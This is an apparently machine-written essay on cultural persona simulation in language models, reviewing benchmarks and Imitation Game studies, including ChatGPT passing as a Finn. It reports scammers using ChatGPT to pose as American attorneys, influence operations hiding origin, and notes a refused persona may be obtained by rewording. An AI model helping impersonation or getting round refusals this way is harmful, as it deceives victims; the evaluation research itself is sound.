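# Cultural persona simulation as a dual-use capability in language model evaluation

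## What is cultural persona simulation, and what makes it dual-use?

In cultural persona simulation, a language model answers or behaves as if it were a member of a particular national or professional culture. Researchers use it to stand in for survey respondents, and companies use it to guess how customers will react to a product. Ordinary users do it whenever they ask for text that sounds as though someone else wrote it, such as a reply in American English in the style of a lawyer.

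An immigrant tenant might send that request because the landlord has kept the deposit, the tenant's English is shaky, and a letter that reads like a lawyer's is harder to ignore. A scammer might send the same request, word for word, to persuade a victim that they are chatting with an American attorney. The tenant is an invented case, but the scammer has real counterparts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Operation "False Witness", a fake-law-firm scam whose operators asked ChatGPT for replies in "American English" or in a lawyer's style, mostly while translating messages. The same reply may suit the tenant and the scammer equally well, but the tenant would sign it with their own name and the scammer with an attorney's.

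Some benchmarks (standardised tests with fixed tasks and scores) reward a model for answering as a member of a given nation or profession would. The word "persona" covers several different things, and until they are distinguished, it is hard to tell whether a high score also means that the model would be more useful to a scammer.

### Personas and cultures

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a model whom to speak as. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) collected the prompts from 47 earlier papers and found that they varied in role format and in the cue that carries the identity. Some prompts assign the model an identity, some ask it to think of such a person and answer about them, and some stage an interview in which the model supplies the next answer. The cue can be a surname, a plain description, or a form-like list of categories. Across five open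 models, interview formats and surnames produced less stereotyping and answers closer to the opinions that members of the groups had given in surveys. The results of a test of how well a model speaks for a group therefore depend partly on the prompt.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that AI research often confuses personas with personalities. A persona is a set of specific details about a person, and their example is a middle-aged grocery executive who bowls and likes spaghetti. A personality trait such as extraversion affects how any such person comes across.

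A national culture is the set of norms, expectations and ways of speaking that people who grow up in a country tend to share. A professional culture is the equivalent for an occupation. For example, lawyers or nurses learn in training and at work how to phrase a warning or what to leave unsaid. Most problems with the concept of culture arise because both definitions describe tendencies, which individual members may not share.

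In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to imagine being born and raised in a particular country. They justify using the country as a unit of study by pointing out that average personality differs between countries, with lower extraversion in East Asia, for instance. But they also cite research that found regional differences in personality within the United States, and their human comparison data come from 212,625 Americans and only 98 Saudis. Even when a difference between two national averages is well measured, one can infer little from it about an individual from either country.

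Other researchers have tried finer categories. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives each country four personas, one each for young, middle-aged and older people and one for the whole population, all built from averages in a large international values survey. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from ten cultural variables instead of a country. The variables can combine into 93,312 profiles, and the model picks a country that plausibly fits the profile it is given. Both methods are improvements, but neither solves the problem, because an average still hides the differences within an age group and ten variables still leave out most of a person's life. Occupational categories have the same problem, since a public defender and a mergers lawyer may hold the same licence but spend their working days very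 differently.

The simplification is itself harmful. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems meant to imitate people, lists the main complaints: models flatten groups into monoliths, describe them as outsiders would, and encourage the idea that identity is rigid and innate. Lutz's team found an example. Their prompts were entirely in English, yet up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions and social media bios for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for every other racial or ethnic group. General progress may not fix these problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), who trained a model specifically to simulate human behaviour in *OdysSim*, warn that a model can get better at simulating the average person without getting better at simulating any particular population, and that their own training data over-represent English-language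 and Western sources.

### Knowing, serving and posing

Three abilities hide inside the lawyer request, and a model could be good at one and poor at another.

Knowing about a culture means being able to answer questions about it, such as what an American security deposit is for or how formal a lawyer's demand letter usually sounds. Cultural competence is the ability to understand and help people of a culture well. Posing as a member means speaking as one of them. A court interpreter knows a culture and serves its members without posing as one. Posing can require very little knowledge, as when a con artist's victim knows even less about the culture.

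The tenant wants a model that knows how American lawyers write and can help someone who doesn't. This involves little impersonation, as long as the letter does not claim to come from a law office. The scammer needs to pose as someone else and remain convincing when the victim writes back.

Olteanu and colleagues define roles that make the difference easier to see. The *target* is the person or group that a system simulates, the *interactor* deals directly with the simulation, the *spectator* only watches it, and the *operator* builds or runs it. Lawyers are the target in both of the opening cases. The interactor in the honest case is the tenant, who knows that the lawyerly voice comes from software, while the interactor in the scam is the victim, who does not. Their survey also includes a legal consultation service in which software agents play a receptionist, a lawyer, a secretary and a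 boss. These agents pose as members of a profession, but this isn't deception if the clients understand what they are dealing with.

Impersonation is narrower than cultural persona simulation. It means presenting oneself as someone else, or as a member of a group one does not belong to, so that others believe it. An impersonator passes when the judges take them for a genuine member. Passing depends on who is judging, since a fake American attorney should find it harder to fool a real one than to fool a frightened pensioner. An insider judge is a member of the imitated group who tries to tell the genuine from the imitation.

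People can use a model to fake a nationality as well as a profession. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, very likely based in Russia, whose operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian to write comments, mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic clues to where they came from. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used made-up Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. Such efforts are influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them.

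### What "dual-use" adds

A technology is dual-use if it can do substantial good but also harm in other hands. People who worry about nuclear and biological research have argued over the term for decades. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, apply it to simulations of people, using immigrants as an example. A simulation of how an immigrant population behaves could help a government test which support policies improve housing or access to healthcare. The same simulation could help a nativist government find the enforcement strategy that drives out the most people.

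The harm in that example comes from predicting a group accurately, not from impersonating anyone, and it would arise even if every output carried the label "synthetic". The same skill can also cause harm through impersonation. Zhou and colleagues write that the fidelity that makes simulators useful could also make automated interaction "feel more human than users expect", and they list the impersonation of real people and of demographic groups among the misuses. They raise this as a consideration for release and did not measure it.

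The worry is reasonable, but kitchen knives and spreadsheets are also dual-use, so we need to ask how much harm a model adds. Uplift is the improvement in a person's success at a task that comes from having the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as performance with the model divided by performance with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and finds that safety evaluations rarely measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For the fake attorney, the comparison is with a translation service, a letter template and perhaps a hired English speaker, all of which scammers had before.

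### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model asked to write as a New York attorney may refuse, add a note that it is not a lawyer, or comply for two paragraphs and then drift back to sounding like a helpful assistant. None of these responses shows that the model is unable to write as an attorney.

A capability is what a model can do. On one philosophical account, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, count biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits among propensities, and they show that the two call for different mathematics. The usual model of a capability gives the chance of success on a test item as

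P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x). When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half. With an invented slope of a = 1, a system two points above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time. More ability never hurts.

More of a propensity can hurt. Romero-Alvarado's team illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a system can miss it by being too timid or too reckless. So they multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

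P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A rescales the hill-shaped curve so that it peaks at 1. In the experiments, propensities and capabilities together predicted a model's behaviour better than either did alone.

A model's willingness to take on a persona can plausibly also be too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, the tenant's letter sounds like a chatbot wrote it, and if it is too strong, the model gives legal opinions as if it were a lawyer. The battery of 28 propensities by Romero and colleagues includes one similar to the second failure, ultracrepidarianism, which means answering as if expert when one is not. The battery doesn't include the tendency to pose as a member of a group.

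The distinction between a model's capabilities and its propensities matters for misuse because propensities can be changed, as Romero-Alvarado's team did with prompts alone. A model that declines to play the attorney by default may do it very well once the request is reworded, and if its weights are public, anyone with the equipment can retrain it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has them examine propensities as well as capabilities when they look for sources of serious risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

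Telling the two apart from a score is harder than defining them. Lutz's team had to discard responses in which the model dropped its persona and answered as an AI assistant. Zhou and colleagues found that a comparison model trained on generic instruction data wrote replies about twice as long as people's, full of headings and stock assistant openings. Training on their collection of human interactions brought replies to human length and cut the stock openings by more than half. These measurements would change in much the same way whether the training taught the model a new ability or only changed its default behavior.

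### The question for an evaluator

The central questions are whether a benchmark score for cultural simulation also measures skill at impersonation, and what an evaluator should do if it does or if nobody knows.

The first part is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Treating a simulation score as a measure of impersonation requires further evidence, because the test was built for a different purpose.

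*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classic requirements for checking what a test measures. Tests of the same thing should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that thing from others (discriminant validity). Here, models that score higher on cultural simulation would have to fool insider judges more often. This link would also have to hold after controlling for general ability, because stronger models do better at nearly everything, and a simulation score that rises with impersonation only for that reason doesn't measure anything specific to culture.

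Evaluators sometimes have to decide before such a study is done. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world, and a mistake in either direction does harm. If evaluators treat every gain in cultural simulation as a gain for fraud, they may hold back an improvement that would have got the tenant's deposit returned, without stopping any scams. But if they assume the two are unrelated, they may publish a ranking of which models are best at posing as an American lawyer.

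## What do benchmarks of cultural simulation reward?

Most benchmarks with "culture" or "persona" in their names score something other than how well a model poses as someone, so they can't show which models are best at posing as, for example, an American lawyer.

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 20 culture benchmarks by how they treat culture: as facts a person can recall, values a group shares, behaviour in a particular situation, or a source of stereotypes and bias. Most of the prominent ones treat it as facts or values. Sorting benchmarks by what a model has to do to earn a point is more useful to an evaluator worried about misuse. Some require the model to match survey answers from people in a country. Others require it to behave tactfully in a social scene, help a user from a particular place, or do a piece of work as a professional would.

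### Matching the answers people gave

CulturalPersonas, which Dey and colleagues released in 2025, covers Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. For each country, the team collected 30 highly cited academic articles and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract ten cultural norms from them. One of the Brazilian norms is *jeitinho*, a knack for improvising quick ways around problems. GPT-4o then wrote ten everyday scenes for each norm and five questions for each scene, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), for a total of 500 questions per country and 3,000 overall. In one *jeitinho* scene, Lucas is late for a meeting, cuts through the side streets and comes across a street festival. The model must answer as Lucas by choosing one of five options, which range from exploring the festival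 (high openness) to sticking to the route (low openness).

For each country, two students born and raised there checked the material. They reviewed all ten norms but only 10 of the 100 scenes and 50 of the 500 questions. Each pair agreed at least 90% of the time on whether a norm was representative.

The "born and raised in" prompt also tells the model that it practises many of the country's traditions, and names two of the norms. In the multiple-choice version, the researchers record the probability the model assigns to each answer, then use those probabilities to sample as many answers as there are people in the human data. In the open-ended version, the model writes a sentence or two, and software measures how closely the text resembles each of the five prepared answers. Human raters scored 540 of these texts, and their scores correlated with the software's at 0.61 to 0.73, depending on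 the country.

The human data come from an existing collection of responses to a 120-item personality questionnaire. Respondents rated short statements about themselves and never read about Lucas or the festival, so the benchmark compares a model's choices in invented scenes with people's self-descriptions on a different test. The Saudi sample is also small, at 98 people. If 30% of a random sample of that size gives some answer, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, compared with about 0.2 points for the much larger American sample. A model could therefore match the Saudi sample closely and still differ from Saudis in general by several percentage points.

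Dey's team score the match mainly with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it would take to turn one spread of answers into another. Moving a tenth of the answers by one step on the scale costs 0.1, and moving them two steps costs 0.2. On a five-point scale the total is

W = |F(1) − H(1)| + |F(2) − H(2)| + |F(3) − H(3)| + |F(4) − H(4)|,

where F(k) is the share of the model's answers at k or below and H(k) is the same share for people. The fifth term is always zero, because everyone has answered 5 or below. The shares in this table are invented.

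| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Model that leans high | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Model that always answers 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The running totals for people are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. For the model that leans high they are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, so the gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 0.7. For the model that always answers 3 they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the gaps of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 0.8. This model's average is exactly right, but it scores worse than the model that leans high because its answers have none of the population's variety. The team's other measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, takes only the largest gap, so both models would score 0.3.

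This kind of match between two spreads of answers is called distributional alignment. CulturalPersonas reports a gain in it as its main result, which comes from changing the test rather than the models. With the same three models, the new scenes produced answers that were 12% to 34% closer to the human data than five older personality tests did in multiple-choice form, and 4% to 17% closer than two older tests did when the models wrote freely. Removing the country and the norms from the prompt increased the average distance from the human data by 31.2% for Brazil and made the least difference for the United States. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, which were small at the time and are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current system can do.

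An example from Dey's team shows how far this is from testing whether a model could pass as a member of a culture. The model is asked how it would respond after upsetting a colleague at work. Speaking as a Japanese person, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would bow deeply and express regret, which the team considers the most culturally appropriate of the responses they compare. A Japanese reader might agree, or might think that only a foreigner would mention the bow. The human raters judged how strongly a response expressed a trait, so their ratings don't show which reaction Japanese readers would have.

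### When only the average counts

A model that always answers 3 would be safe from criticism in Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, because their measure uses only average answers. They put a 24-question international values survey to eight models, using persona prompts such as "an average person from Japan". Each model answered the survey 50 times for each of six countries and 50 times with no country named. The average answers then went into formulas for six cultural dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The formula for individualism, for instance, is

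35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C,

where m04 is the average answer to question 4 and so on, and C is a constant that centres the scale. Since 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means hardly any, a population comes out as more individualist if it values personal time above job security and interesting work above a job that family and friends respect. To get the distance between a model and a country, Luther and Brown take the gap on each of the six dimensions, ignore its sign, and add the six gaps together.

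The Japan prompt cut DeepSeek V3.1's distance from Japan from 251.87 to 97.95 points, but GPT-5's only from 255.07 to 252.55. GPT-5's answers still changed a great deal. Its individualism score fell from 78 to −4, far past Hofstede's published figure of 46 for Japan, and its indulgence score (roughly, how freely people enjoy themselves) fell from 84 to −11. On Hofstede's masculinity dimension, where Japan's measured score is very high, GPT-5 dropped from 68 to 22. It ended up almost as far from Japan as it had started, partly because it exaggerated some differences and partly because it moved the wrong way on others. Distance alone therefore can't show whether a model failed to adopt a persona or exaggerated it.

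The models did worse with France. Given a French persona prompt, all eight came out closer to the United States than to France. Over all six countries, every model except Llama 3.1 moved closer to the country named in the prompt. Luther and Brown overstate these improvements because they divide by the distance after prompting instead of the distance before. They report DeepSeek V3.1's fall from 1,037 to 792 as 30.87%, but it is 23.6% of the starting distance.

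Asking a model to answer as an average person 50 times is also odd, because the variety in the answers comes from a setting that makes its word choice more random, not from differences between people. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (January 2026) addresses this by giving the model a different persona for each combination of ten cultural variables and comparing distributions of answers. The researchers gave the personas 36 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They grouped the answers by continent, by urban or rural home, and by education, then used the Wasserstein distance to compare each group with real respondents of the same kind. The alignment score, which is one minus the average distance, was 0.79, or 0.81 when larger groups counted for more. About 90% of questions fell within a distance of 0.4,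 but only 57% fell within 0.2. Two other models had similar overall scores.

It is hard to tell how impressive a score of about 0.8 is. The researchers used every combination of attitudes once, so a rare or nearly impossible combination counted as much as a common one, and they acknowledge that this describes what is possible, not what is probable. Such an artificial population still reached that score, which suggests that moderate agreement on these questions is fairly easy to get. The ten variables also come from the same survey as the questions, so telling a model that its character is devout and proud of the country gives it a good part of what it needs to answer.

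### Behaving well in a scene

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests behavior that surveys cannot show, such as whether a model would schedule a meeting on someone's national holiday. It has 3,060 scenes, written by hand and set in 60 countries. In one, the model under test plays Sasha, a Moroccan programmer who has to settle a work schedule with Jim from Thailand. Their absent colleague Mary is Dutch. Another model plays Jim, with secret instructions to cause trouble.

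Jim starts by proposing dates that include 27 April, which is King's Day in the Netherlands. The model earns a point for awareness if it notices the problem unprompted. Jim then hints that something is wrong with the date, and the model earns a point for knowledge if it can identify the problem. Finally, Jim suggests that everyone work overtime on the holiday, although Dutch people value leisure highly. For behaviour, a model scores 3 for reaching its goal while respecting the others' norms, 2 for respecting those norms without reaching the goal, 1 for pursuing the goal regardless of those norms, and 0 for failing at both.

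GPT-4.1 did best on behaviour, with an average score of 2.16 and full marks in 57.7% of scenes. In nearly all the others it scored 1, meaning it pursued its goal and ignored the other person's norms. GPT-4o knew the most everyday cultural facts, identifying 61% of them when Jim prompted it, but it noticed only 45% of the conflicts unprompted. GPT-4.1 knew slightly fewer facts but noticed 69% of the conflicts. Reciting a custom and thinking of it at the right moment are evidently different skills, which is a good reason to test models in scenes as well as with quizzes. GPT-4o was also the judge, and its scores agreed with human labels more than 88% of the time on a sample of 450 scenes.

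Some of the answers that earn points on these benchmarks would not help an impostor. Wu's team describe models that avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch patient because the flowers are associated with death in China. The Dutch make the same association, so the models did the right thing without knowing the Dutch custom. That reasoning would be polite in a visitor, but someone pretending to be Dutch would arouse suspicion by giving it.

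More importantly, no points depend on whether Sasha seems Moroccan. The benchmark asks the model to play a persona, then scores how that persona treats people from other countries. The model could play Sasha in a generic voice and still get full marks if it remembered King's Day. For value questions, Wu and colleagues also chose only views that over 80% of a country's respondents shared. This gives the test clear right answers, but the model never has to deal with someone who departs from their country's norms, such as a Dutch colleague who wants to work on the holiday.

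### Helping a local user

In a third group of benchmarks, the model stays an assistant and the user has the persona. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations with users from ten regions of East and Southeast Asia. It divides the regions into 58 subgroup identities, such as Malaysian Chinese who follow Taoist and Buddhist traditions, and covers seven areas of life, including food, money, health and ritual.

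One simulated user is a Malaysian Chinese father who needs space in a hotel for a tea ceremony on the morning of his child's wedding. He asks what to get in writing from the banquet manager, and a few messages later he mentions that he will bring incense and an altar. A hidden file lists what could go wrong: open flames might break the hotel's fire rules, and the seventh lunar month is a bad time for a wedding. Another model writes the father's messages, revealing his needs gradually without stating the taboos. The assistant sees only the chat and has to work out the rest. A judging model that sees the hidden criteria scores the assistant for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and in the published example it gave 5, 4 and 4.

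Across 14,610 such conversations with 18 models, GPT-5 mini gave the best help. Tan and colleagues then trained models on 27,860 of their best sample dialogues. The training improved the models' help and raised their scores on separate multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge, which is some evidence that both kinds of test measure a common ability.

The judging model also rates each conversation for naturalness, plausibility and cultural typicality. These ratings are the closest any of these benchmarks comes to measuring whether someone sounds like a local, but they check whether the simulated conversation is realistic enough to use and don't count towards the assistant's quality score. If the father were a real impostor, the risk would lie in his lines, but the benchmark ranks the assistant.

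Two newer benchmarks follow the same pattern. *CulSTAR* (2026) extends the CultureConverse method to longer conversations, where a constraint mentioned early can matter again much later. *CCBENCH* (2026) asks health questions. The user never says "as a person from", so the model has to infer the user's values, such as respect for authority, from an earlier conversation and then satisfy a checklist. Both benchmarks reward attention to a particular person, which is much of what cultural competence means in practice.

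*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests office work rather than conversation. Its 1,600 tasks, in seven languages and eight cultural settings, give the model a named user with a job, a place and a folder of files. The model must update spreadsheets, book appointments or write emails for that person. People with local expertise checked that the tasks were realistic. A model succeeds only if the finished work passes every check and all other files are unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 49.2% of tasks, GPT-5 in 48.8% and Qwen3-32B in 48.0%.

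Culture explains only part of those failures, and the overall score mostly measures how carefully a model does clerical work rather than its cultural skill. Gemini's finished work passed the checks in 59.3% of tasks, so it lost about ten points by damaging files it should have left alone, which would be just as bad in any country. Its success rate was 58.4% in American English and 38.6% in Chinese. That gap could reflect weaker Chinese, unfamiliar document conventions or harder tasks, since the researchers built each setting separately instead of translating one set of tasks.

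The model writes the emails in the user's name and with the user's permission. If a task doesn't set its own criteria, the email needs a suitable greeting and closing, a clear message and a consistent tone. It might pass even if a German recipient could see at once that no German had written it.

### Working as a professional

National benchmarks far outnumber tests of whether a model can act like a member of an occupation. The most useful recent study, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), measures how a role changes models' work rather than ranking them by how well they play it. It uses real requests from chat logs in which users had assigned a role such as cardiologist or data scientist. It compares each request with and without the role, adding the same strict rules to both versions, such as a fixed number of sentences or a closing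 phrase. A simulated user then continues each conversation for three to five turns.

The table gives the change when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale. Expert depth means reasoning that goes beyond a generic explanation, and procedural fidelity means that the finished plan, document or code is complete and usable.

| Model | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Strict instruction-following |
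|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

Assigning a professional role can substantially raise a model's scores. In one case, a model was asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, it described an ordinary prediction system. When the prompt included "as a data scientist", the response used methods suited to rare cases and included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, which is standard for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. Most of the models improved on both measures of professional work, and the average gains remained after adjusting for response length, but Claude Sonnet 4.6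 got slightly worse on both.

Instruction-following fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models that Ji and colleagues tested. Software checked whether the models followed the rules, so bias in a judging model could not have affected the result. The drop is a serious problem for anyone who needs a report in a fixed format. It would matter less to someone posing as a cardiologist, because a patient is unlikely to detect the deception by counting sentences.

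Invented detail is more relevant to impersonation. The researchers checked whether responses contained statistics, studies, names or quotations that nothing in the request supported, but not whether these details were false. Most models did slightly worse on this check when given a role, mainly because they wrote more, and the drop disappeared after adjusting for length. Of Qwen3.5-397B's 321 failures with a role, 32.7% involved unsupported statistics and 25.2% involved named people, places or institutions. An unsupported figure might reassure a layperson but make a real cardiologist suspicious. The researchers counted such figures as faults either way and did not test their effect on readers.

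Ji and colleagues also scored style, but only for the responses with a role. Models reproduced a profession's tone more readily than its point of view. Human annotators agreed poorly about tone, and the researchers treat those scores as descriptive only, so the difference is weak evidence about what reveals an imitator.

Other work scores the role-playing itself, usually as persona fidelity, or how consistently a model's output shows its assigned traits. In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 profiles of ordinary people from blog posts, including their occupation, values and experiences. The tested model plays one of these people in a social scene, and three judging models rate it on eight qualities, including accuracy of behaviour, immersion and coherence. If the judges disagree strongly, they debate and a fourth model decides.

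A controlling model monitors the scene and can end it once the character has shown enough of their background, personality, values, interests and experiences. This makes testing efficient, but people don't behave like that. A nurse can chat at a bus stop for ten minutes without revealing anything about nursing or her values. A model that scores well for displaying its persona may be learning to display too much of it. Nurses would need to judge whether that makes it more or less convincing to them.

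### What the scores leave out

Answering in a way that helps a model pass as one member of a population can make it worse at matching the population as a whole. In the invented example above, the model that always answers 3 is the furthest from the human data. But 40% of the people also answer 3, so nobody could identify the model as a fake from that one answer. An impostor only needs to resemble one believable person, often quite an ordinary one.

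The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose half a population is religious and opposed to divorce, and the other half is neither. A model that answers each question by tossing a coin would match the population's split on both questions exactly. But half of its simulated people would have a combination of traits that nobody in the population has, and a few minutes' conversation might expose them. Dey's team compare each trait separately, and Luther and Brown compare only averages, so neither measure would catch this.

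The tests of social behaviour and of help for local users do not measure imitation. A model earns no credit for a convincing Sasha, and the assistant only has to be useful to the father. These tests are therefore poor evidence about impersonation, although they are better evidence than survey matching about whether a model can serve people well. The professional tests come closer to measuring imitation, since a fake attorney would want expert depth and the right tone. But a checklist can show only that a response contains what an expert's response should contain, not whether another attorney would believe that an attorney wrote it.

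Language is another gap. CulturalPersonas, SocialCC and the World Values Survey study all use English, though in most of the countries they cover, an insider would probably notice a slip in the local language long before an unusual view on festivals. CultureConverse and WorldBench use local languages, but neither rewards the tested model for sounding native.

Insiders take part in many of these projects. Two Brazilian students checked whether the norms were Brazilian, and local annotators checked whether WorldBench's office tasks were realistic. But they were checking the tests, not the models, and two students are too few to represent all of Brazil. AlKhamissi and colleagues list treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture among the field's recurring faults. None of these benchmarks scores models by showing insiders a model's words alongside those of a genuine member and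 asking which is which, though other researchers have done this.

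## Can a model pass as a member of a culture or a profession?

In the late 1980s, long before computers could hold a convincing conversation, Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, ran tests that asked insiders to pick out pretenders. From 2004, he and his colleague Robert Evans turned these tests into a research method, the Imitation Game, which they explain in *Quantifying the Tacit* (2014).

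### The Imitation Game

A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to two hidden people, a genuine member who answers honestly and a pretender who tries to answer as a member would. The judge then decides from the answers which is which. Because judges choose their own questions, the researchers don't have to settle in advance what every Christian or physicist ought to know. The test is based on a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. The mathematician Alan Turing had already adapted that game by putting a machine in the man's place, and more recently *Who are you?* (2026) has adapted it to the imitation of particular individuals.

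Collins and Evans use the game to study interactional expertise, which is fluency in a group's talk without the ability to do what the group does. In Collins's example, someone who spent enough time with cyclists could learn to say everything there is to say about riding a bicycle without ever getting on one. In the strongest version of the idea, no test that uses only language could distinguish such a person from a practitioner. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, admit that they didn't really believe this. They began testing people who had been blind from a very early age to find where the claim failed, and were surprised when they couldn't.

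Collins had in mind people who learn to talk about a practice through years of conversation with practitioners, without doing it themselves. A language model looks like an extreme case because it has no body, but it learns from what practitioners write, which is different from conversing with them. In the 1990s Collins argued that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised through such conversation.

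Collins also took the test himself. He had spent about a decade among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves (faint ripples in spacetime). He could discuss their work but could not do the calculations or help build a detector. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a second physicist. Nine more physicists then read the paired answers, knowing that Collins had written one answer in each pair. Seven could not decide which answers were his, and two thought that Collins was the physicist.

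Researchers summarise such results with the identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and a ratio of 0 is what guessing would produce. A negative ratio means that more judges mistook the pretender for the real member than identified the pretender correctly. Collins's ratio was (0 − 2)/9 = −0.22. Nine judges are too few to show that he was more convincing than a physicist, but they did not find him easy to spot.

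Collins and Evans acknowledge that the rules helped him. The rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal questions such as who had supervised his PhD, and the researchers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. A con artist claiming to be a physicist would not have these protections.

### Why the judge has to be an insider

In 2015, after some years away from the field, Collins repeated the test with eight new questions and more kinds of people. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32. Gravitational-wave physicists gave others in their field an average of 27 points and gave Collins 25. They gave 19 to astronomers and astrophysicists who worked in the same department as some of those specialists, and 17 to social scientists who knew Collins's research. When two social scientists without that background marked the same answers, all four groups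 scored between 17 and 20, so their marks barely separated the specialists from the others.

Language models can also pass as experts among people who don't know the field. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) compares ChatGPT's answers about gravitational waves with those of a model that drew on ten fringe papers. Only ChatGPT agreed with the experts, but the non-physicists on the research team say they could not have seen the difference without the experts' help. If an evaluator asks members of the public whether a model sounds like a physicist, a yes is therefore very weak evidence that it answers as a physicist would.

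Insiders also know things that are never published. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming to link gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it, because Weber had by then lost all credibility in the field. To an outsider, the paper still looks like a possible Nobel Prize discovery. A model that learned its physics from published papers might cite it approvingly, and a specialist would notice immediately.

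### ChatGPT plays a Finn

The fullest recent test of whether a model can pass as a member of a national culture comes from Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 play the pretender in Finnish. They preregistered their prediction that it would fail.

There were good reasons to doubt that a model could pass as a Finn. Models learn from far less Finnish than English text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Many Finns use AI and might recognise its style. In earlier Imitation Games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

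The researchers recruited through Tampere University's participant database in May 2026. Of the 66 people who signed up, 36 finished. Each played judge and respondent at the same time. A judge's question went to another participant and to the model, and the two answers appeared together. The judge chose which one they thought a human had written, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three questions, and about five on average, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole exchange. A game took 30 to 100 minutes.

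Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a persona prompt that would produce a credible imitator. The model proposed a Finnish student or working adult, aged 18 to 35, who chats casually and imperfectly. The researchers used this prompt in every game, adding only an instruction about the length of answers. This method makes the test easier to repeat in another country, because the result depends less on the researcher's skill at writing prompts.

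Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 were wrong. The other three came from judges who gave the lowest confidence rating, which the researchers counted as undecided. The identification ratio was therefore

(17 − 16)/36 = 0.03.

The judgements on individual questions show the same pattern, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided, for a ratio of −0.02. The model passed by the researchers' preset standard, which required that the final ratio not differ significantly from zero.

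### Why colloquial Finnish misled the judges

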